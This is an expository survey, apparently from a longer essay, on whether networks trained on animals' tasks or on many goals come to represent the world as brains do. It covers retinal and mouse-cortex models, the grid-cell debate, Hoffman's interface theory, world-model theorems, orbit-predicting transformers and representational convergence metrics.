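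## Networks trained on an animal's task as a test of prediction

Researchers can give a network a rough version of an animal's sensory input, some of the animal's physical limits and a task that matters in its life, then train it and compare its units with the animal's neurons. They can also build two networks that differ in only one respect, whereas even closely related species differ in many. Slapik (2025), for instance, compared networks of different depths that shared the same data, task and training method.

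How much a match tells us depends on how the researchers used the neural data to get it. If they already know what a cell responds to and adjust the training until a unit does the same, they have fitted the result rather than predicted it. The same is true to a lesser degree if they compare dozens of networks with the recordings and report the best one. Most numerical comparisons also deliberately fit the network to the data. For each neuron, researchers use regression to find the weighted sum of network units that best reproduces its responses to some images, then test that sum on other images.

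### Retinas and the brains behind them

Many of the frog's optic fibres respond to specific features, such as a small, dark, moving object, whereas the most common output cell in a primate's retina transmits something much closer to the raw image. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) asked whether such differences could come from the amount of brain available to process the eye's output.

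They trained convolutional networks to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories. The first two layers stood for the retina and the rest for the brain. To imitate the narrow optic nerve, they cut the number of channels (filters) at the retina's output from 32 to 4, 2 or 1. They also varied the number of convolutional layers in the brain from zero to four, and trained ten networks of each design from different random weights.

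With 32 channels, most of the model retina's output units responded to edges at a particular angle. With four or fewer, they responded to a bright spot with a dark surround, or the reverse, and the edge detectors appeared one layer later. Mammals have the same arrangement, with centre-surround cells in the retina and edge detectors in the primary visual cortex. Between the two, the signal passes through a relay in the thalamus, which has about as few cells as the retina has output cells, and these are also centre-surround. When the team added a second narrow layer to imitate this relay, its units became centre-surround too.

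The retina's response depended on the depth of the brain. With a deep brain, the response was close to a weighted sum of pixel brightness. Such a sum explained 90 per cent of the variance with four brain layers and one channel. With a shallow brain, the retina discarded more of the image but made the ten categories easier to tell apart. A network with few later layers has to start extracting useful features early, because it can't pass the image on and leave that to later layers as a deeper network can.

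This fits what biologists know about mice and primates. The most common output cell in a mouse's retina seems to act as an alarm for predators overhead. In primates, nearly linear "midget" cells make up half of all retinal output cells and over 95 per cent of those in the centre of the retina. But Lindsey and colleagues knew about this difference in advance, and large animals also have strongly nonlinear cells. The networks were also trained only on still images, while most known feature detectors, including the frog's, respond to motion. So the model suggests that an animal with a small brain should have feature detectors in its retina, but it doesn't predict which features they should detect. The team proposes a better test, recording complete populations of retinal output cells from many species while the animals' retinas are exposed to the same scenes.

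### The mouse's blurred view

Networks trained to label photographs had predicted activity well in primate visual cortex but poorly in mouse visual cortex. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, tried to make the networks more like the mouse visual system. They lowered the resolution of the images, used fewer layers, and replaced the labels with a contrastive objective, in which the matching pairs were altered copies of the same picture. The recordings came from 1,731 neurons in six visual areas of mice looking at 118 natural scenes. The team fitted regressions on half the scenes and tested them on the other half.

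| Network | Image width in pixels | Objective | Score on mouse neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (deep) | 224 | labels | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | 64 | labels | 33.2% |
| VGG16 | 64 | contrastive | 37.8% |
| AlexNet (shallower) | 64 | contrastive | 41.3% |
| Four-layer network | 64 | untrained | 32.8% |

The best network reached 90 per cent of the score obtained by predicting one mouse's neurons from another's, while the original VGG16 reached 56 per cent. Nayebi and colleagues call the change of objective their main finding, but in the table's sequence of changes, lowering the resolution added more (7.2 points) than switching to the contrastive objective (4.6) or using a shallower architecture (3.6). The untrained network, with random weights and blurred input, did about as well as a VGG16 trained on a million labelled photographs at the same resolution.

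The choice of 64 pixels has some independent support, because a mouse can resolve roughly one pixel per degree and its visual cortex covers 60 to 90 degrees. The contrastive objective has less independent support, because the team found it by comparing many objectives with the recordings. To explore why a mouse might benefit from it, they then simulated a rodent that collected rewards in a maze. When its visual system was trained on photographs and then frozen, the rodent earned an average of 297 points with contrastive training and 262 with labels. When the visual system learned in the maze itself, the rodent earned 462 points with training on the rewards and 412 with contrastive training, but the contrastive version did better on new tasks such as judging the size and position of objects. A mouse that has to do many things with one small visual system might therefore do well with a general-purpose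 objective.

The training data were the least mouse-like part of the model. Most of the networks were trained on photographs collected for human categories, and these networks predicted mouse neurons better than those trained inside the maze. The maze's simple graphics may explain this. Until someone trains the same networks on realistic footage from a mouse's surroundings, we can learn little from the model about how a mouse's visual experience shapes its cortex.

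### Evolved eyes and a fly's wiring

The models of Lindsey and Nayebi use a fixed eye design. In 2025 Tiwary and colleagues let simulated animals evolve their eyes together with the networks that process their input. Animals that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, somewhat like a compound eye, while those that had to tell objects apart evolved sharp, camera-like eyes. The task thus influenced what information reached the network. But the researchers chose which eye designs mutation could produce, and they compared the results with broad types of eye rather than with recordings from neurons.

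In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues built far more of the animal's biology into their network. They used the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's motion pathways, and set the properties of the individual neurons and synapses by training the network to detect movement in video. The activity of the trained cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This is close to a real prediction, because the training used no recorded activity. It shows how much the wiring and the task together determine about the cells' activity. Because the wiring was itself a product of evolution, the model doesn't show that the task alone would lead a learner to the same cells.

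### Grid cells

A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places on the floor. These places form a hexagonal lattice, where each has six equally distant neighbours. Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and belong to a handful of modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

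Grid cells help an animal with *path integration*, which means keeping track of its position by adding up its own movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews an experiment in which removing one type of receptor disrupted grid cells, spared other spatial cells and made animals worse at path integration. Researchers dispute whether a network trained on path integration will develop grid cells, and so whether the task explains why brains have them.

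In 2018 two teams suggested that networks trained to path integrate, or track their position from their own movement, would develop units resembling grid cells. Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to report their coordinates and found grid-like units, although many of the grids were square. Banino and colleagues wrote that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). In the 2023 version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they wrote that hexagonal grid cells develop in networks that path integrate and whose firing rates can't be negative. However, they found the patterns in Banino and colleagues' networks no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

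The networks of Sorscher and colleagues did not output coordinates. They had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, and the shape of that activity matters a great deal. According to the theory, a network's units pick up the spatial frequencies that are strongest in this training target. For a plain bump of width $\sigma$ (a Gaussian), the strength at frequency $k$ is $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$. This is greatest at $k=0$, so nothing repeats. Now subtract a second bump that is twice as wide and has the same total, which surrounds the peak with a ring of negative values:

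$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}-e^{-(2\sigma)^2k^2/2}$$

The strength is now zero at $k=0$, fades at high frequencies, and peaks in between, at $k\approx0.96/\sigma$. Three waves at that peak frequency, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a hexagonal lattice of firing places, so the programmer sets the lattice's spacing by choosing $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 12 centimetres, the waves are about 78 centimetres long and the firing places are about 91 centimetres apart.

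### The challenge and the replies

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to path integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the architecture, the training method and the target, and searched mostly around settings that had already produced grid cells. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if a single unit passed a threshold. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few had a unit that passed.

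Networks that had to output coordinates or plain bumps did not learn grid cells. Networks trained on the subtracted bumps sometimes did, mainly with one version of the subtraction, which Sorscher and colleagues had used in their code but not described in their papers. Real place cells have no negative surround, their firing fields vary in size, and many fire in several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets this variety, the networks tracked their position just as well, but the grid cells disappeared. The networks that did form grid cells had only one module, and its spacing depended on the width of the target.

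Sorscher and colleagues published a response, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By this account, Sorscher and colleagues interpreted the criticism as being about hidden fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory already explained when grids appear. They also defended the subtracted target as robust to changes in width and presented new code in which plain bumps produced lattices.

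Schaeffer and colleagues answered that they objected to a target that contains the grid's frequency from the start, not to tuning itself. The response had tested widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. When they tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, grids still appeared at some widths and not at others. The new code used a different architecture and produced square lattices. These disappeared when the team reduced dropout (the random silencing of units during training) or changed the learning rate, and the networks still path integrated without them. The most damaging evidence is Sorscher and colleagues' own finding that simple networks with no information about movement could also form grids when trained on the subtracted targets, so path integration can't have produced the hexagons in those networks.

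Dorrell and Whittington think path integration plays a smaller role but still matters. They don't consider sensitivity to settings a decisive problem, since the brain might use the right settings, and they see the unrealistic targets as a bigger one. But networks trained on these targets without path integration form hexagonal cells whose lattices fall into two groups, rotated 30 degrees from each other, unlike those in real modules. When the network also has to path integrate, the lattices align.

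A short track with positions numbered 0 to 11 shows why regularly spaced firing would be useful. One module has three cells that each fire at every third position, and another has four cells that each fire at every fourth. Position 7 activates cell 1 in the first module and cell 3 in the second, because dividing 7 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing it by 4 leaves 3. Each position activates a different pair, so seven cells can distinguish twelve positions, which would take twelve cells if each position had its own. A step to the right moves the activity on by one cell in each module, wherever the animal is. If the cells fired at irregular places, the animal would have to learn the effect of a step separately for each combination of cells.

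Because the pattern is regular, every cell in the three-cell module responds the same way at positions 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the module cannot distinguish them. A system that only had to represent position, and never update it, would usually do better with a less regular pattern. Aligned lattices are therefore good evidence of path integration, but hexagons alone are not.

Learning several grid-cell modules requires a further change to the objective. Many earlier objectives kept rewarding a network for separating positions it could already tell apart, which favours a single module. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge without researchers building them in, and both use an objective that stops rewarding separation once two positions are far enough apart. One model is their own. The other is by Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading critics, who have therefore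 also trained path-integrating networks that learn grid cells. This result supports their original claim that the task alone is not enough, but it also shows that a more complete objective may be enough.

Even networks that develop grid cells may not compute as the brain does. In standard recurrent networks, units with striped firing patterns do most of the path integration, and the network can still path-integrate without its grid cells. In the brain, some cells respond both to a grid of places and to a direction of movement, and their estimated connections are consistent with a circuit that uses them to shift activity across a grid-cell module. No trained network has yet reproduced this mechanism.

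Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that trained networks would have led anyone to predict grid cells before their discovery. Samsonovich and McNaughton had already come closer with a hand-designed model, in which a brain with a limited number of cells could track position by reusing them at regular intervals. They correctly predicted the repetition but expected a square lattice instead of a hexagonal one.

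### How alike two mice are

In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues reported that path-integrating networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. But when Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks of this kind, they found few grid cells and only one module. They suspect that the networks score well because a regression does better when it has more varied patterns to combine. Among the published architectures, those whose activity spread over more dimensions scored higher. That evidence is preliminary, but Bosch and colleagues likewise note that very different networks tend to match brain data about equally well when the mapping from network to brain is flexible.

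Requiring a model's units to match neurons one to one would be too strict, since two animals of the same species don't match that way either. Even the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose to set the standard by first comparing animals with each other. Researchers look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use mappings from that set to compare the model with the animals, and a good model should match them as well as another member of the species does.

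The team tried this on networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Even between these networks, matching single units worked poorly. Linear regression predicted the units' outputs only moderately well, but it predicted their summed inputs, before each unit's nonlinear response, very well. A mapping that undid the nonlinearity, applied a linear map and then restored the nonlinearity predicted the outputs much better. It also distinguished different layers well, so the extra accuracy didn't come from a mapping flexible enough to match any set of units to any other. An approximate version also gave the best predictions between mice. In human brain scans, which are too coarse to show single neurons, linear regression did best.

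Activity in two animals' brains should be predictable from each other, so Thobani and colleagues test both how well a model predicts the brain and how well the brain predicts the model. If a model has three unrelated features and the brain has only one of them, the model predicts the brain perfectly, but the brain predicts only a third of the model. In their tests, several networks predicted human brain activity nearly equally well, but brain activity was clearly better at predicting the networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other, as the visual cortex does. Predicting a model from the brain can also mislead, because a feature that seems to be missing from the brain may belong to neurons that nobody recorded.

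The result also depends on the stimuli, as any similarity score does. Two mice could agree on all 118 scenes and still differ on a distinction that the scenes didn't test.

### What the task left open

None of these models matched the animal through training on the task alone. In Lindsey and colleagues' object recognition networks, the kind of retina that developed depended on the depth of the model's brain, and centre-surround cells appeared only with a narrow optic nerve. The mouse model needed blurred images and few layers, and the fly model needed the fly's wiring. Researchers had to add limits on firing and an objective that rewards telling all positions apart to get a full set of grid modules. Anatomists can measure an optic nerve or a wiring diagram without knowing what the neurons will do, so a model built on those measurements is really tested when its responses are compared with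 the neurons'. A match that depends on the subtracted place cells is weaker evidence, because no independent measurement supported them.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude more generally that a network's resemblance to a brain doesn't reveal what the brain is optimising, because different objectives can have the same solution. Even the right objective may not produce the brain's solution, since it may have several. They expect a task to predict what a network represents better than how its neurons represent it. For example, any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will have to represent something like round red objects, but which neurons do so, and in what combination, depends on energy, the number of neurons and the accidents of evolution or training. Consistent with this, they could decode position from most of their thousands of networks, but only a few represented it with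 anything like a grid.

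## Whether many goals force a learner to represent the world as it is

Huh and colleagues argue that having many tasks pushes a learner towards representing reality. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman reaches almost the opposite conclusion about animals. His *interface theory of perception* holds that natural selection favours perception that tracks payoffs (effects on survival and reproduction) over perception that tracks the truth. He compares perception to a computer desktop. Dragging an icon to the bin deletes a file, although nothing inside the computer looks like the icon or the bin.

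### Perception tuned to payoff

Suppose two newts, P and D, choose between pools with depths from 1 to 6 but can see only three colours. Their eggs do best at medium depths, because shallow pools dry out and deep ones contain fish. The colour P sees depends on how well eggs do in a pool, while the colour D sees depends on the pool's depth.

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
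| Payoff for eggs | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Newt P sees | red | amber | green | green | amber | red |
| Newt D sees | red | red | amber | amber | green | green |

Newt D's perception is *veridical* in Hoffman's sense, because its colours preserve the order of the depths, while newt P can't tell the shallowest pool from the deepest. Suppose each newt chooses between two pools, each equally likely to have any depth. Newt P finds a green pool, worth 10, in five cases out of nine. In three cases its best pool is amber, worth 5, and in the last case both are red, so it averages 7.22. Newt D finds an amber pool, worth 10, in five cases out of nine, but its other pools are worth only 2.5 on average, so it averages 6.67. If newts reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, newt P's descendants will eventually replace newt D's.

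Hoffman and his collaborators found the same pattern in simulated evolution, where perception tuned to a single payoff function consistently drove veridical perception close to extinction (recounted in Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022, *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*). The result depends on the payoff rising and then falling. If the payoff always rose with depth, newt D's colours would track depth too.

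### Counting payoff functions

Humped payoffs are common in nature. People, for example, die from too much oxygen as well as too little. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) asked how often a payoff function would preserve the structure of the world. A payoff function preserves the order of depths if it either never falls or never rises as depth increases.

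With $n$ depths and $m$ payoff values, there are $m^n$ possible functions. The team left out the $(m-1)^n$ functions that never reach the highest payoff. A function that never falls must give the deepest pool the highest payoff, which leaves $\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}$ ways to fill in the other depths. The same number never rise, so the share that preserves order is

$$\frac{2\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}}{m^n-(m-1)^n}$$

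This counts the completely flat function twice, which doesn't affect the limit. For six depths and three payoff values, the share is 42/665, or about 6 per cent. For eleven depths and eleven values, it is about two in a million, and it approaches zero as both numbers grow. Prakash and colleagues prove similar results for rearrangements of objects, for rotations and for the probabilities of events. They conclude that selection almost surely makes our perception of these structures non-veridical, and that even space and time are part of the interface.

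The calculation treats every payoff function as equally likely. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice, and say that anyone who prefers another must derive it from natural selection. But in 454 of the 665 functions they count for the newt, the payoff changes direction at least twice as depth increases. Berke and colleagues point out that perceiving a quantity would be useless if nearby amounts had unrelated payoffs, so an animal that perceives depth presumably lives where similar depths have similar payoffs. This is a good reason to reject the figure of zero, but it doesn't show that selection favours veridical perception, because the payoff for eggs changes smoothly and still favours newt P.

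The requirement also seems odd for rotations. Payoffs would preserve the structure of rotations only if they ran in a circle, with the highest followed by the lowest. Yet fruit flies have a ring of neurons that tracks their heading, presumably because this helps them with many tasks whose payoffs aren't circular.

Another objection is that a payoff function might nearly preserve the order of the world. Prakash and colleagues answer that it would also nearly preserve countless structures that the world doesn't have, so selection wouldn't favour the real one over the others. This is a good answer for a single payoff function, but they also note that the payoff depends on the animal's state and activity. Eucalyptus leaves benefit a hungry koala but not a well-fed one looking for a mate. Their theorems cover one payoff function at a time, while an animal usually uses the same eyes for all its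 payoff functions.

### One pair of eyes for every goal

Suppose the newts also have to hide from herons, and that deeper water is always safer. The payoffs for hiding are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, from the shallowest pool to the deepest. Each of newt P's colours covers one pool from the shallow half and one from the deep half, and the two payoffs average 5, so the colours don't help it choose a safer pool.

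| Average payoff | Eggs | Hiding | Both equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newt P | 7.22 | 5.00 | 6.11 |
| Newt D | 6.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 |

Merging the shallowest and deepest pools did no harm when only eggs mattered, but the shallowest pools are the worst places to hide and the deepest are the best. Newt D does slightly worse on eggs but much better on hiding, so it now does best overall.

Berke and colleagues tested this idea in simulated evolution. Their agents chose among 11 amounts of a resource but saw each amount only as red or green. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents, each with a random assignment of colours to amounts. In each of 100 rounds, an agent learned which payoff function applied, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and took an item of that colour. An agent's colour assignment stayed the same whichever payoff function applied. Agents then reproduced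 in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations in their colour assignments. An assignment counted as veridical if a single cut-off separated the red amounts from the green ones. The payoff functions were smooth curves, and the team excluded any that only rose or only fell, since those automatically favour veridical perception.

With one payoff function, a veridical strategy was the most common after 1,500 generations in only 8 per cent of simulations. That share rose to 12 per cent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Few animals have 2,000 separate goals, but these functions were drawn at random and many were nearly the same. The variety of the goals mattered much more than their number. With just two functions, veridical strategies won in about 10 per cent of simulations if the functions were almost identical, 91 per cent if they overlapped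 by half, and all of them if they overlapped by a tenth.

"Veridical" here means only that an agent can tell small amounts from large ones. The result also depends on a shortage of percepts. A newt with six colours wouldn't have to merge any pools and could assign the colours in any order without losing payoff. Berke and colleagues add that an animal with more perceptual dimensions than goals might devote one dimension to each goal.

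They also assume that goals can't change perception. For example, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them equal. Psychologists dispute how generally this holds. A newt that could switch to newt P's colours when laying eggs and newt D's when hiding would do better than either newt.

### Other objections and Hoffman's answers

Hoffman and Manish Singh considered the possibility of several payoff functions in 2012. According to Berke and colleagues, the pair saw no principled reason why more functions would produce veridical perception, and left the question open until someone modelled it. The simulations provide such a reason, at least for simple cases.

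Berke and colleagues reject the possible defense that perception tracks an average of all the payoffs, arguing that fitness depends on the payoff at the moment of acting. A newt that saw only the average would rate the deepest pool at 5, although the pool is worth 0 for eggs and 10 for hiding.

Berke and colleagues list several other critics. Jonathan Cohen and Shimon Edelman objected to the theory's account of veridicality, and Barton Anderson objected that it neglects adaptation during an animal's lifetime. Zygmunt Pizlo pointed to experimental evidence that perception is accurate. F. K. Jansen asked how an interface could work in situations new to the animal. New situations are also a problem for a network that has learned only what its training rewarded.

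The theory may also seem to undermine itself, because biologists learned about evolution by observing organisms and DNA, which the theory treats as icons. Prakash and colleagues answer that their argument needs only an abstract process of variation, selection and retention. That makes the theory consistent, but the evidence that this process shaped our eyes still comes from observing organisms.

They also argue that physical measurements are themselves a kind of perception, so a match between perceived loudness and measured sound pressure may only show that two parts of the interface agree. This argument seems hard to refute by experiment, but it doesn't apply to the simulations, because there the programmer decides what the world is like.

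### Agents that must contain a world model

AI researchers ask a similar question about *world models*, which agents can use to predict how their surroundings will change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many kinds of model, and that a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define the term strictly, as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of long-term goals must contain one.

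In their setting, a goal is a sequence of steps to complete, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

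In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets and infers probabilities from its choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70 per cent of the time. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals: that the door opens at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or that it opens more than $r$ times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. A perfect robot chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6 or less and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 7 or more. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability of a push opening the door is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

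Even a mediocre agent's behavior can yield a fairly accurate model of its environment if its goals are long. If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals of 101 steps, the error in the estimate of $P$ is at most 0.1. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents handled longer goals.

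The team proves that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if the agent is perfect. To open the door with its next push, a robot needs to know which push is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Having many goals therefore doesn't force an agent to learn these probabilities if all the goals are short.

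The theorem has other limits. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. It also assumes a fixed list of states and defines the goals in terms of them, so it doesn't explain how a learner would come to divide raw images or text into those states. The model can also leave out rare events, because an agent can be competent with little information about them.

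The original proof assumed that the agent sees the complete state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions and needs far fewer goals. Competence across the whole environment is a harder assumption to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents generally can't achieve this in a large world, so real agents are competent only in some parts of it, and their behaviour may reveal much less about the other parts.

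### Good predictions of orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns the physics behind them. They trained a transformer to predict where planets would be next, using ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variance in position.

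The team then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The team searched for formulas that fitted the network's outputs for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

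This doesn't refute the argument from many goals, because the network had many examples but only one task. Kepler could predict orbits accurately from ellipses before Newton explained them. In a more direct test of what a narrow objective leaves out, the team trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello, then trained them further to report the positions of the pieces. The networks often got the board wrong, but the board they reported frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Like newt P, they tended to merge states that had the same consequences for their task.

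The input format may also have been a problem. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own initially random vector, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. They trained new transformers on plain coordinates, with noise added so that the networks learned to cope with small errors.

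What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, it could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). If a planet has mass 1 and its position at step $t$ is $x_t$, then for a short time step $\Delta t$

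$$x_{t+1}\approx x_t+(x_t-x_{t-1})+F\,\Delta t^2$$

With only two positions, the network already has everything on the right side of the equation except the force $F$, so it almost has to compute $F$ in some form. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse instead, and it predicted more accurately when it did. Both networks represented something true about orbits, and the architecture determined whether the force or the ellipse was easier to read from the network.

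Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training used in this test can destroy the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment and left the network's weights unchanged, a linear probe could recover the inverse-square pattern, even under conditions outside the network's training. In their comparisons, methods that retrained the network could lower the correlation with the true physical quantities from above 0.90 to about 0.05. During retraining, the network discarded speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and relied on mass, which stays constant.

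This is a good reason not to conclude that the original network contained no information about force. But the equation above shows why a probe might find the force in any network that holds three successive positions, whether or not the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network would use Newton's law when it learned a new task from a few examples, and a successful probe doesn't show that it would.

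### Which goals are enough

Adding goals helps only if they depend on different features of the world. If two states have the same payoff for every goal, a learner can merge them without doing worse at any goal. With twenty more goals that have the same payoffs as the newt's eggs, the learner could still treat the shallowest and deepest pools as alike. Adding the single goal of hiding would separate them. The goals must also extend over several steps for the learner to know how likely events are, as the result about immediate goals shows.

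The same machinery has to serve these goals, without room for a separate shortcut for each. It is unclear how well large networks meet this condition. They have much more capacity than a newt with three colours, and the network that Vafa and colleagues trained behaved as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. But they had never trained it on a range of tasks that one law would have served.

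A learner may be able to achieve every goal in one environment perfectly without knowing what causes what. Richens and colleagues give the example of two features that change together. An agent can plan with the probabilities of their joint changes without knowing which feature influences the other. It needs to know this only if it has to keep succeeding after the environment itself changes.

A better test for orbits would therefore include tasks where the path isn't an ellipse, such as predicting the motion of a spacecraft that fires its engine or passes between two stars. The force law would help with all of these tasks, so training would push a network with limited capacity toward learning it.

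## How much separately trained networks really share

If learning many tasks pushes capable networks towards one representation, networks that different teams trained on different data should be similar, and better networks should be more similar. In 2024, measurements by Huh and colleagues seemed to show this for language and vision models. But a similarity score can also rise because a network is larger or because the test contains few items. In 2026, two teams checked for these effects and disagreed about what similarity remained.

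### What chance contributes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger networks score higher by chance. The first is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose two unrelated "networks" each assign a random vector with $d$ entries to each of $n$ items. If $d$ is large compared with $n$, the vectors within each network are nearly all at right angles. Both tables of similarities then show each item as similar to itself and almost nothing else, so the networks' CKA score is high. For normally distributed entries, the score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for 128 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units, the width of the largest language models in the comparison. Real activity varies along fewer directions, so its chance scores are lower, but they still grow with width. The chance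 score for shared neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width.

Depth can also raise the reported similarity between networks. Researchers don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, while a 24-layer and an 80-layer network give 1,920. The best of 1,920 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144, even if the networks have nothing in common.

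To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one. They recompute the score for every pair of layers, keep the highest, and repeat this at least 200 times. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, a real score $s$ becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so chance accounts for the large model's whole advantage.

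The team applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The correction mostly removed the growth of global similarity with ability, but all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on both kinds of measure. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

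The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace the lost trend to taking the best score over all layers. The layers that score highest after shuffling may not be the ones that match best, so one layer with a high chance score can raise the threshold for the whole model. In LLaMA language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of each model alone. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend kept its original direction. So the 2024 trend in global similarity was poor evidence of convergence, but the correction doesn't rule it out.

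### Ten neighbours among 15 million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the shared-neighbour score but enlarged the gallery, the set of items searched for each model's nearest neighbours. They compared DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model, with the language model OpenLLaMA. In a gallery of 1,024 captioned pictures, the two models shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours. In a gallery of 15 million, they shared only 0.8 per cent, though this is still far above the 0.00007 per cent expected by chance.

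A vision model and a language model can agree on nearest neighbours because the gallery is small and has few close matches. If it has only one other car, both models will probably pick that car as the nearest neighbour of a car. In a larger gallery, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

The task gets harder for any two models as the gallery grows, so the team also compared models that take the same kind of input. Agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell about fiftyfold between images and text, from 0.058 to 0.001. It stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Two vision models from different families agreed less than these same-family pairs, but their agreement held up much better than agreement between images and text. New captions of about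 500 words raised the image-text scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

Allowing several correct matches also lowers the score. When Koepke and colleagues added more images for each caption, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while RSA and CKA hardly changed. The extra images filled up one model's list of neighbours without changing how the two models arranged the items overall. The team treats this drop, unlike the one in the large gallery, as a fault in the measure.

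### How local is "local"?

Image-text agreement did not fall when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the gallery instead of the nearest ten items. Because ten out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, they argue that the "local" similarity in Gröger and colleagues' results is coarse, and that the local trend that survived and the global trend that vanished both reflect the same broad overlap.

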